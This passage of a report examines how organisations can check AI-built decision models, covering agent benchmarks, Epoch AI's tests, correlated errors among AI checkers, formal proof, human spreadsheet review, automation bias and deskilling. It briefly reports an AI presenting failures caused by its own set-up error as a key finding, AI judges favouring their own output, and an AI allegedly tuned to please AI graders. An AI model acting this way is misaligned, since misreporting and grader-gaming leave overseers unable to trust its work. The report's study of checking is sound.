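Tests from late 2026 cover more of the work that surrounds a model, such as finding the right figure among many files. In one, AA-AnalystAgent, the AI system answers questions from real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five of five attempts, according to OpenAI figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). A system with a 91% chance of answering each question correctly on each attempt would score about the same. So a single answer is right more than 62.5% of the time, but an analyst who pulls the same figure every month would sometimes get a different one.

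Google DeepMind and the testing firm Artificial Analysis built a broader test, Multimodal Knowledge Agent, with experts from 83 professions. *Piszą wiersze, a nie radzą sobie z planem budynku* (2026), an article on the Polish technology site Spider's Web, describes the test's 200 tasks, each of which would take an experienced specialist three to eight hours. One task is similar to model review. The AI system gets plans of five floors of a building, cross-sections and exterior drawings, and must find where doors, windows and other features do not match. Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest on the whole test, meeting 56.6% of the harder criteria, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 54.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 53%. The differences between the three are too small to rank them.

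These percentages are the average share of criteria met, and the share of reports without errors can be far lower. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a test of long office tasks in which the leading system, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of tasks. Fable 5 is no longer the newest version, and the test involved thousands of disorderly files, which few modellers face. But small errors matter in a decision model, because one wrong cost or misplaced unit can spoil the result even if 95% of the work is right.

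### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested whether AI could do its staff's jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, outline a first round in October, with six AI systems and 11 tasks that ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch graded the results against a list of what it would expect from an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the AI.

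In *We tried to automate Epoch*, the leading systems, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn that this does not mean AI is two-thirds of the way to automation, because the systems may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. AI did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. Epoch had dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 now usually gets it right on the first try.

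One failure from that round could easily occur in a decision model. Epoch asked GPT-6 Astra to run a small pilot experiment on other AI systems. Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the systems could do. The code had run and the figures were real, but they resulted from a mistake in the set-up. A health model would go wrong in the same way if it counted patients who stopped attending as recovered, and someone who read only the report would have no reason to doubt the result.

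In November Epoch repeated the exercise with newer systems. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six met the employee standard on any task. Graded by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's combined index of benchmark results. An organisation choosing between them by benchmark scores would not have foreseen this gap.

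The best result was on analysis, where two Claude systems analysed a data centre at the level of a contractor. That is below what Epoch expects of its own employees, but organisations do pay for work at that level. On research tasks, the systems tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempt and have trouble picking out the most important findings. Relying on the first attempt is probably the most serious problem for a modeller, because the choice of structure comes early and everything else depends on it.

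Hong also found that the AI systems preferred their own output to better work by people. The evidence comes from only a few tasks at one research group, Epoch, which set both the tasks and the standard. If the preference holds more widely, however, it weakens the case for letting an AI system judge whether its own model needs changing. Zvi Mowshowitz makes a related complaint in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), though it is his impression rather than a measurement. He thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

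### The arithmetic of a second checker

An organisation could have a different AI system check the model, or use two AI checkers so that one might catch what the other misses. How much this helps depends on whether they miss the same errors. Suppose each checker misses a share q of the errors, and their misses have a correlation of r. The correlation is 0 if one checker's misses give no clue to the other's, and 1 if both miss exactly the same errors.

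share that both miss = q² + r × q(1 − q)

The first term, q², is the share that both would miss by coincidence. The second is the extra overlap that comes from being alike. This second term is the covariance, which measures how much the two sets of misses tend to occur together. It equals the correlation multiplied by q(1 − q), the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability q.

| Each checker misses | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
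|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of errors | 16% | 28% | 40% |
| 10% of errors | 1% | 5.5% | 10% |

The second checker will catch a share (1 − q)(1 − r) of the errors the first one misses, which we get by dividing the formula by q and subtracting the result from 1. If the second checker catches 60% of errors in general, it will catch 60% of the first checker's misses when r is 0, 30% when r is 0.5, and none when r is 1.

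In the bottom row of the table, where each checker misses only 10% of errors, a correlation of 0.5 leaves five and a half times as many errors as independent checking would. As AI checkers get better, a growing proportion of the remaining errors will come from weaknesses they share. Better systems are still worth having, because two good checkers with much in common leave fewer errors than two poor ones, but the number of checks becomes a bad guide to how safe the model is.

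The formula treats all errors alike, which is a simplification. Two AI systems may make different typing slips but share every misunderstanding that comes from the specification, because both have read the same one. In the phone-line example, if both systems had only the average of 54 calls an hour, r would be close to 1 for the error of leaving out the morning rush.

### How far AI systems share errors

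In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson had 27 programs written separately to the same specification and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. Some inputs are hard for everyone, and people with similar training make similar mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies this finding to AI systems that write, protect and test software, and collects recent measurements.

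Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with AI. Five coding agents, running on 23 AI systems, wrote 48 programs from the original specification, which describes a missile-launch decision. The programs shared many failures, which clustered where the specification was difficult or ambiguous. Taking a majority vote among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131.

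Nogueira and colleagues tested 12 AI systems on 224 programming problems. Programs from different systems failed the same tests much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A majority vote among five programs gave less than half the improvement that five independent programs would have given. The choice of systems to combine mattered far more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt.

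Goel and colleagues compared many pairs of AI systems and found that their mistakes became more alike as the systems became more capable. They also found that AI systems acting as judges favoured systems similar to themselves. Panickssery and colleagues had earlier found that AI judges can recognise their own text and give it higher marks than people do.

This evidence suggests a correlation well above 0 and well below 1. The studies cover software and test questions, not funding formulas or forecasts, and Ghanem treats the idea that AI systems in all three software roles fail together as an untested hypothesis. The evidence from programming probably applies to coding a decision model, which is much the same activity, but its implications for choosing assumptions are less clear.

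The results also suggest using AI to rebuild models independently as part of review. This used to take a modeller days, but three AI systems can now each rebuild a model from its specification in an hour. Where the versions disagree, somebody should look, and will often find that the specification is unclear at that point. Agreement is less informative, since it is fair evidence against random slips but weak evidence that the systems correctly understood a sentence all three could have misread in the same way.

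### Measuring independence

Standards for checking software have long relied on organisational independence, meaning that a different team with its own managers and budget does the checking. Ghanem argues that this no longer guarantees independent judgement, because two separate firms may use the same AI system. Buying from different suppliers doesn't guarantee it either, since their systems may have learned from the same public code. He concludes that independence depends on the particular pair of builder and checker, and that somebody has to measure it.

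His measure compares the checker's miss rate on the builder's own errors with its miss rate on errors from elsewhere. Suppose an agency has 200 small modelling tasks with known answers. The AI builder gets 20 wrong, and the AI checker misses 14 of those 20, or 70%. Staff also plant 100 errors of their own in other models, and the checker misses 40 of them, or 40%. The ratio is 70 ÷ 40 = 1.75. A ratio of 1 would mean that the checker misses the builder's errors no more often than it misses others. If the agency relied on the 40% miss rate, it would expect undetected errors in 4% of the 200 tasks, but the true figure is 7%.

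The agency would have to repeat the exercise whenever a supplier updated either system. It would also need people who can write the tasks and plant realistic errors. If the planted errors are easier to find than real ones, the checker's general record will look too good and the ratio will be too high. The result would apply only to the kinds of error in the test set. Still, the work is modest compared with the harm a wrong model could do, and it gives the agency a measurement instead of the supplier's assurance.

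The argument also applies to people, who share training and habits with one another. Ghanem notes that a person who reads the AI's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it.

### Where machine checking is strong

Some of the lost independence can be restored without adding people. Ghanem's main candidates for this are deterministic tools, which apply fixed rules and give the same result every time. A program that checks units, or compares an output with a known answer, shares no training data with the AI that wrote the model, and its result does not depend on how plausible a formula looks. For the errors it covers, it is as independent as a checker can be, and it can run on every version of the model at almost no cost.

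AI systems do very well when they have checks like these. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a 2025 competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA, they searched real software for security flaws with no human help. They found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted, and 18 real ones that nobody had known about. If a program crashes on a certain input, that is plain evidence of a flaw, even if people had thought the code was sound.

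Formal proof is the strongest check. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language precise enough for a small program to confirm every step. In November 2026 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The Lean version had 17.4 million lines until Anthropic used Claude to cut it to 76,000, as Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (2026) reports. The program can check even the longer version, which no one could have checked by reading it. It applies the same rules whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof, so it doesn't matter whether the author and the checker were trained alike.

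A team could prove some properties of a decision model, such as that a school funding formula always distributes exactly the available budget and never gives a school a negative amount, for every possible set of pupil numbers. In a Markov model, the shares of patients in all the states should always add up to one. Even without a proof, automated tests of such rules on thousands of random inputs would catch many mistakes that a tired reader would miss.

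### What a proof leaves open

A proof shows that something follows from a stated set of definitions and assumptions, but someone still has to judge whether those are the right ones. Even in mathematics, people help make that judgment. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that after an AI system at OpenAI produced a proof of the Yang–Mills problem, a question about the theory of elementary particles, physicists appointed by the company affirmed the Lean version. A computer can confirm the steps, but only a person or system that understands the physics can assess whether the formal statement expresses what physicists mean by the problem.

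Engineers have the same experience with software. Ghanem's example is seL4, the core of an operating system, whose developers proved that it meets its specification. The proof is one of the field's best-known successes, and the developers explicitly stated that it relies on assumptions about the hardware and some of the surrounding code.

The gap between the specification and the real problem is usually much wider for a decision model. In the phone line example, someone could use the usual assumptions about queues to prove that with 54 calls an hour, 10 minutes a call and 11 staff, the average wait is below three minutes. The proof would be sound, but callers would still face the long morning queue. More proofs would not help, nor would more AI checkers that compared the spreadsheet with the same specification.

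Ghanem concludes that people must keep authority over the specification. The argument is mainly about who is entitled to decide what the model should do, rather than who is able to spot a gap, so it holds even if a capable AI system questions the specification. Such a system might well ask whether calls bunch together in the morning, as they do at many call centres, and organisations should invite such questions. However, it cannot find out about this office's mornings unless someone gives it the hourly records or asks the staff. Once the pattern is known, the office still has to choose whether its three-minute target applies to the whole day or to every hour. With 11 people on duty all day, the phone line might meet the whole-day target on some days but would almost never meet the hourly one.

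## What skill a human reviewer needs and how many errors reviewers find

People who search a spreadsheet for errors find about 60% of them on average, and they tend to think they have found more. The experiments behind that figure mostly tested whether people could spot a faulty formula or number. A reviewer of a decision model also has to notice what is missing from it, judge whether its answer is plausible, and get somebody to act on any problems.

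### Six parts of the skill

Take a health agency that is deciding whether to send staff to older people's homes to prevent falls, by fixing loose carpets and fitting grab rails. An AI system writes a spreadsheet with these inputs:

- 2,000 people would get a visit, at £100 each.
- 30% of them fall in a typical year.
- 10% of those who fall go into hospital, where a stay costs £8,000.
- Visits cut the number of people who fall by a quarter.

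The spreadsheet reports savings of £1.2 million a year for visits that cost £200,000.

A reviewer who can read the calculation would find the mistake. The visits would keep 150 people from falling. Only 15 of them would have gone into hospital, but the formula counts the cost of a hospital stay for all 150. The correct saving is £120,000, which is less than the visits cost.

A reviewer who never opened the formulas could still reject the £1.2 million saving by estimating the most the programme could save. Of the 2,000 people, 600 fall and 60 go into hospital, at a total cost of £480,000, and no programme can save more than that. The arithmetic is easy, but the reviewer has to think of doing it, because the total cost appears nowhere in the spreadsheet.

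A reviewer also needs to know other ways to build the model. This one assumes everyone is equally likely to fall, but a modeller who had worked on similar problems would probably separate the people who fell last year from the rest. Suppose there are 400 of them and 60% will fall again, compared with 22.5% of the other 1,600. The total number of people who fall is still 600, but visiting only the 400 would cost £40,000 and save £48,000, so the smaller programme would pay for itself even though the full one does not. A reviewer who only corrected the formula in the original spreadsheet would not discover this.

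A reviewer also needs to know the subject and its data. If the 30% comes from a survey that counted every fall and the 10% comes from ambulance records, the two figures should not be combined, because many people who fall never call an ambulance. The spreadsheet would overestimate both hospital stays and savings. Someone who works with ambulance records would know this, but a very good programmer might not.

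Judging uncertainty means knowing how far to trust the result. If the trial behind the "quarter" was small, visits might actually prevent anywhere from 5% to 40% of falls. The small programme would then save between £9,600 and £76,800, and it would break even only if visits prevented about 21% of falls. A report that gave only the £48,000 figure would not show how close the decision is.

A reviewer's skill is wasted if the reviewer cannot get the model changed. If the agency's director has already promised the £1.2 million to the finance ministry, for example, the reviewer needs access to someone who can stop the decision and a career that does not depend on the director's goodwill. Bank supervisors use the term "effective challenge" to cover this standing as well as expertise and independence.

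### What a commissioner can learn

The commissioner, who asks for a model and uses its results, can learn several of these things without training in modelling. Comparing a saving with the total bill takes multiplication and a habit of asking questions. Anyone can ask for a low and a high estimate, or for the source of each figure. Commissioners often know the service better than a modeller does, and they usually have more power to delay a decision. Reading spreadsheet formulas takes some practice, and reading code takes more.

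People seem to learn which other structures were possible mainly by building models. Alderson (2026), in *The Future of Operations Analysis in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, describes how military analysts progress. Junior analysts can solve a clearly stated problem and check the solution. With more experience, they can turn a vague goal into a defined problem and weigh the trade-offs. Senior analysts can work out what matters in a chaotic situation. Alderson, who chairs the operations research department at the US Naval Postgraduate School, thinks this progress takes a lot of work and is much easier with an expert mentor.

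Alderson's list of questions for model builders includes what the answer should look like. A commissioner can learn to make such rough estimates, but someone who has built many models has made far more of them and has often found out afterwards how wrong they were. His account draws on teaching and older research about expertise, not on an experiment, and his department trains the analysts he thinks organisations need. Still, it fits the falls example, where a commissioner could have rejected the £1.2 million figure but would probably not have thought of splitting the 2,000 people into two groups.

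### Choosing what the model should measure

Alderson passes on the late naval analyst Wayne Hughes's rule of spending a third of the available time defining the problem. Jay Simon and Johannes Ulrich Siebert tested AI on one part of this work, listing the objectives a decision should serve. INFORMS's *Generative AI Can Brainstorm Objectives but Needs Human Expertise for Decision Quality* (2025), a press release from the publisher of their study, summarises the results.

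Simon and Siebert compared objectives generated by AI systems such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 with those that professional decision analysts had written in six published studies. They rated the AI lists on nine criteria, including completeness and redundancy. Most of the AI's objectives were reasonable individually, but the lists were incomplete and repetitive and often included means as well as ends, although the researchers had explicitly told the systems to avoid this.

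In the falls example, "more home visits" is a means, and matters only because it may lead to fewer injuries. A list with "more home visits", "fewer falls", "fewer injuries" and "fewer hospital stays" would credit a grab rail four times for much the same benefit. A lunch club that made people less lonely would look worse than it should, and would get no credit if nobody had put loneliness on the list. A reviewer who checked only the calculation would miss both the repeated counting and the omission.

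Ralph Keeney, a pioneer of the method behind the nine criteria, looked at two of the AI lists. He thought both were better than most individuals could create, but that neither was fit for comparing options. His view supports using AI at this stage, since many commissioners would do worse alone, and having an analyst prune the list. The AI lists became shorter and more logical when the researchers combined step-by-step reasoning with an expert critique-and-revise method. The systems they tested are now old, and newer ones may need less correction.

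### How many spreadsheet errors people find

Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii has studied spreadsheet errors since the 1990s. In a typical experiment, researchers plant errors in a spreadsheet and count how many the participants find. In *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016), Panko reports that participants found an average of 60% of the errors across nine experiments with more than 1,000 people.

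Panko's *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) reports two experiments in which people searched spreadsheets for errors. Dennis Galletta and colleagues ran an early one in 1993. In Panko's own experiment, from 1999, people searched alone and then met in threes to pool their findings and look for more. For a 2004 thesis, Warren Anderson tested 65 people who had used spreadsheets for nearly seven years on average. *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (Bishop and McDaid, 2008) compared 13 professionals, mostly accountants, with 34 accounting and finance students. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) used 97 errors that students had made by accident, because planted errors may be unlike real ones.

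| Experiment | Who searched | Share of errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Galletta and colleagues, 1993 | Accountants and business students | 56% |
| Panko, 1999 | Individuals | 63% |
| Panko, 1999 | Teams of three | 83% |
| Anderson, 2004 | Experienced spreadsheet users | 37% |
| Bishop and McDaid, 2008 | Professionals | 72% (found and corrected) |
| Bishop and McDaid, 2008 | Students | 58% (found and corrected) |
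| Aurigemma and Panko, 2010 | Business students | 56% |

The rows come from experiments with different spreadsheets and errors, so Anderson's experienced users were not necessarily worse at finding errors than the students in the other experiments. Only comparisons within an experiment are good evidence about the effect of experience, and their results conflict. Galletta and colleagues found that experienced spreadsheet users worked faster but caught no more errors. Bishop and McDaid's professionals corrected 79% of formula errors, against 63% for students.

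Even there, the professionals did worse on one formula. The formula was set to show a warning when spending passed 7,000, but a note on the sheet gave the limit as 70,000. Among the students, 58% corrected it, compared with 38% of the professionals, who may have understood the logic at a glance and moved on. In another case, 46% of the professionals noticed that a formula referred to the wrong cell and then replaced it with another wrong formula. The AI tools in the BEAMS tests also explained errors much better than they repaired them.

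People are worst at noticing omissions. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) reports that participants in the 1999 experiment detected them much less often than other errors. Aurigemma and Panko separated slips, such as typing the wrong number, from planning errors, in which the builder had the wrong idea before typing anything. Their participants found 69% of the slips but only 48% of the planning errors, which made up 84% of the total. A planning error may leave no visible trace, as in the phone-line spreadsheet that never calculated how long callers waited.

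Software of the time was little help with these accidental errors. Five students ran two checking programs on the spreadsheets and recorded whether each program usefully flagged each error. The programs did so in five of 970 cases. The same kind of software had done quite well on planted errors. In Anderson's experiment, for instance, tools found 82% of the numbers stored as text, while people found 15%. Those programs searched for suspicious patterns and, unlike today's AI systems, could not read a specification, so their low success rate on accidental errors does not predict how today's systems would do.

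### What the detection rates mean for a model

A 60% detection rate may sound adequate, but large models contain many cells. If each cell has a chance p of being wrong and the result depends on n cells, then

chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Panko puts the error rate for simple work such as writing formulas at 1% to 5%. At 2%, a result that depends on 100 cells has an 87% chance of containing at least one error. A reviewer who finds and fixes 60% of errors lowers the rate to 0.8% per cell and the chance of an error in the result to 55%. A team that finds and fixes 83% lowers that chance to 29%. These figures assume that errors occur independently and that nobody makes new errors while fixing old ones, although the professionals in Bishop and McDaid's study did make new errors.

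In Panko's experiment, individuals missed 37% of the errors and teams of three missed 17%. If individuals' misses were independent, three people working alone would together miss only about 5%. But people miss some of the same errors, which the formula for two checkers in the previous section allows for. Teams are still worth having because their gains came from the errors that individuals found hardest.

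These experiments are weaker evidence about whether to employ modellers. They used small spreadsheets, such as payrolls and income statements, that needed little specialist knowledge. They measured the ability to read a calculation and barely tested the other five parts of reviewing. Experienced spreadsheet users had no clear advantage, which shows that an expert's reading alone is not a safe check, but modelling experience may still be useful.

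### People checking AI-written analysis

More recent experiments test whether people can check work that AI has done for them. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, gave ten marketing and sales professionals eight analyses of a television company's sales. The participants used data at work but had no professional programming or data science experience. They saw a plain-language account of what the AI had done, not its code. The researchers warned them on every task that the AI often made mistakes, asked them to list any shortcomings and offered a bonus to the three who did best.

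The ten people in the group did not reliably find any of the flaws, and everyone missed some that could have led to bad decisions. One task asked how much sales would rise if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200. Five people noticed that the AI had tested only $1,000. Most did not object when the AI explained sudden peaks in sales without considering holidays, though anyone in marketing knows that holidays matter. Nobody named the factors that the AI should have added to its sales forecast.

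The participants did find many valid flaws between them, including technical ones. They struggled mainly to apply what they knew to an unfamiliar kind of analysis. This makes it less likely that a commissioner's knowledge of the subject can make up for not understanding the method. However, the study was small and had no comparison group of trained analysts, who might have missed some of the same flaws.

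Beginners can struggle to check code even when they can see it. *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025) asked 32 students to work out what AI-written programs did. Thirteen mentioned not understanding library functions (ready-made pieces of code), and participants often seemed to assume that the code was correct. Labelling code as AI-written may not improve reviews much. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked reviewers' eyes as they read short programs with planted faults, some labelled as AI-written. Reviewers spent longer on the labelled code but did not examine it more critically.

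The closest thing to a comparison of expert-led and AI-led checking comes from social science. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) describes a large 2025 exercise in which some teams worked without AI, some used it as an assistant and others let it lead. The AI-led teams were substantially worse at finding coding and data errors, especially where the code ran but handled the data in a way that made no sense, a type of error that people also find hard to detect. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, so the size of that gap is probably out of date.

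### Why capable people approve bad work

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Alderson cites an experiment in which about 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses assessed past intensive-care cases with the help of AI predictions. They did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were at their best, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. Alderson concludes that organisations should not expect even expert users to recognise and ignore a bad recommendation.

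In an experiment on public decisions, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc asked people to make a decision about a teacher after seeing a prediction of poor performance that conflicted with other evidence. They told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In the next experiment, participants were more likely to follow a negative prediction from either source when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

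The researchers repeated the test with Dutch civil servants. They again found no automation bias, and this time they found no selective use of the advice either. They suggest that the officials had become more careful after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm. These experiments show that people do not always trust a machine more than a person, but people may still trust both too much.

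*Just like I thought*, an experiment with Dutch police officers, similarly found that officers followed AI recommendations that matched their own professional judgement. Explanations of the recommendations had no effect on their trust. All these experiments concern advice about individual cases rather than readable models. But a commissioner who hopes that home visits will save money may well look less carefully at a spreadsheet that shows they will.

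*Thinking is Bad* (2008), by Panko, notes that people find fewer errors when they inspect faster. Aurigemma and Panko give 100 to 200 lines an hour as the limit for careful code inspection. At that speed, one person would need 7.5 to 15 hours to read the 1,500-line health model from the Estima trial, and a team of three would need up to 45 hours of staff time.

Software companies already face this problem on a large scale. Their developers submit each code change as a "pull request", which a colleague is supposed to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a firm that had ordered its developers to double their output. Pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, and approvals without any comment doubled.

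*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen by about half since early 2024. Longer code changes could explain part of the drop. *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined open-source projects and found that 79% of the accepted changes that people had made together with AI received no outside review or comment.

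Lighter review did not visibly damage the software at the firm that ordered the doubling. Developers there reversed more changes than before, but a smaller share of the total. Automated checks had replaced part of the human review, so some of what was lost may not have been necessary. Lighter review is riskier for decision models because their errors are easier to miss. Faulty software often crashes or annoys its users, but a faulty spreadsheet usually just gives a wrong number that people may not recognise as wrong.

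### Unclear responsibility and the Deloitte report

People also check less carefully when they think that checking is somebody else's job. In Significance, a statistics magazine, members of the Royal Statistical Society's AI Task Force argue that no single job in data science combines all the skills needed to evaluate AI systems, so responsibility is diluted and models may get too little scrutiny. They call for a new profession to do this work. They would belong to that profession themselves, but the gap they describe is easy to recognise. For example, a commissioner may assume that the builder tested a model, while the builder assumes that the commissioner will notice anything odd.

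In 2025 a report that cited a nonexistent book passed through both the consulting firm Deloitte, which wrote it, and Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which received it, before an outsider noticed the error. The report was about the computer system that penalises welfare recipients. Christopher Rudge, a specialist in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, saw that it credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. According to iAfrica, academics alleged that the report contained fake references and fabricated quotes, and Deloitte confirmed that its use of generative AI had caused errors in the footnotes and reference list.

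These were citation errors, and nobody has shown that the report contained a modelling error. Rudge noticed them because he knew the field, but a clerk who looked up every reference could also have found that the book didn't exist. In a similar case at the European Union's cybersecurity agency, 26 of one report's 492 footnotes were wrong. The AI law researcher Chiara Gallese blames the lack of a mandatory verification step there, rather than a lack of skill. She is probably right about references, which any reviewer can look up, but there is nowhere to look up whether a model should have treated people who fell last year as a separate group.

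### Ben Green's case against human-oversight rules

Many governments respond to doubts about algorithms by requiring a person to oversee them. Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argues that the evidence suggests people cannot do the job these policies give them, and that the policies legitimise flawed systems. Officials can point to the human overseer instead of fixing the algorithm or asking whether they should use it. If something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the overseer.

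Green also says that overseers are often on a tight schedule with many cases to review, as quoted in *Green*, a university news item (Hindi, 2025).

His argument applies best to systems that score thousands of people, where a tired official reviews each person's case separately. A decision model needs review less often, and a reviewer can spend days on it and inspect every formula. Review can still give false reassurance. In the falls example, a signature from someone who could not follow the calculation would make the £1.2 million look safer than it did before the review.

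An imperfect reviewer is better than none, provided the agency doesn't use the reviewer as a reason to skip testing or to adopt a model it would otherwise have rejected. A person who finds 60% of the errors in a spreadsheet has done something useful if that work adds to the other checks. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and submit both to public review before they adopt the algorithm.

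### Designs that improve checking

Some ways of presenting an AI's work help people find errors. Virk and Liu ran a second survey with 18 people, in which they divided each AI account into clearly marked steps. Eight of nine participants noticed that the AI had tested only one price, up from half in the original survey. Listing two alternatives beside each step had mixed effects. On half the tasks, people who saw alternatives found the most flaws, though usually not the ones the alternatives pointed to. On the price task, only four of the nine who saw alternatives noticed the problem, perhaps because the alternatives were too technical and distracted them. Several participants said they would rather see graphs and concrete results.

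Help that speeds up checking can also make reviewers miss more errors. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) had people check AI answers against documents. Some had only the document, some also saw passages a search tool had picked out, and others saw an AI-written explanation. Both kinds of help saved time and left people confident, but the AI explanations made people rely more on the answers and miss more of the wrong ones. For a decision model, this suggests linking each input to its source passage rather than asking AI to explain why the input is right.

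*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and found no sign that AI code review had removed their difficulties with the volume of work. This result does not show that the tools fail, because developers with the most to review may be the most likely to adopt them.

The best evidence still supports older methods, in which reviewers read the model separately before they meet and go slowly enough to look at every formula. Bishop and McDaid found that people who inspected more cells corrected more errors. When they pooled the results of every possible trio of their students, the average trio had corrected 81% of the errors, more than the average professional working alone. That figure assumes perfect pooling, but it suggests that a few careful people with modest skills can match or beat one expert at finding faulty formulas. They would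 probably not do as well at noticing a missing risk group. Reviewers may also benefit from writing down a rough estimate before they see the model's answer, so that they can compare the two.

Organisations can test their reviewers too. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes a course whose teachers planted small, realistic bugs in AI-written code so that students could practise finding and fixing them. An agency could plant errors in copies of its models and tell reviewers afterwards what they had missed. The planted errors should be realistic, as in a test of an AI checker, and include omissions and wrong assumptions as well as typing slips. The exercise would give reviewers practice and produce some of the evidence that Green wants agencies to have before they rely on human oversight.

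## Whether reliance on AI erodes modelling skill

A reviewer who is good at finding errors today may be worse at it in five years if AI builds all the models in between. Deskilling means losing an ability, or failing to acquire it, because a machine does the work that would exercise it. An experienced modeller's skills can fade, though practice may help, and a new analyst can produce models with AI for years without learning to build one. An organisation can also lose the skill without anyone's ability declining, if its modellers leave and it does not replace them. Practice does not help an agency that has no modellers left.

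AI does not have to reduce skill. In *Operations Analysis and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a set of slides for military analysts, Alderson writes that a skill may improve, fade or never develop when people use automated tools. He thinks the people who improve tend to be those who are already fairly proficient and use the tools to speed up their practice.

### Bainbridge's argument

The worry that relying on automation erodes skill is much older than generative AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described industrial plants and aircraft in which a computer runs the process and a person watches, ready to take over. Engineers automate whatever they know how to, which leaves the person with an arbitrary collection of tasks.

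The operator of an automated plant has to step in when something unusual goes wrong, and so needs more skill than someone running the plant by hand on an ordinary day. But the computer now does the ordinary work that used to keep the operator in practice. Physical skills deteriorate without use, and people find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom need. Operators also learn how to control a plant only by doing it and seeing the results, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have the same skills.

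Just watching is no easier for the operator. Even highly motivated people cannot concentrate effectively for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Keeping a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good way to tell whether a particular decision is right. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators so rarely get to practise.

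Much of this applies to decision models. AI writes the routine formulas and leaves the reviewer to find the unusual faults, such as an average that hides a morning rush. A reviewer has far more time than a plant operator, though, and the office can put off its decision about the phone line while someone looks up Erlang C. But a modeller who has not built a queueing model for ten years might not recognise the problem as a queue, and so would not know to look it up.

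### Experienced doctors after AI arrived

The best-known evidence that relying on AI can make experts worse comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI system for spotting growths, then used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

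Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. Afterwards, on days without AI, they did so in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. Given sampling error, this six-point fall could be as small as 1.6 points or as large as 10.5. It remained after the researchers allowed for the patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors averaged about 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

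The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more people from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, as one would expect if those high rates had been partly luck. Even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, below the old rate without AI, although that difference could be chance. Perhaps the doctors had come to depend on the AI so much that it could not make up for the skill they had lost, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas.

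*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. In the trial, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

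| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
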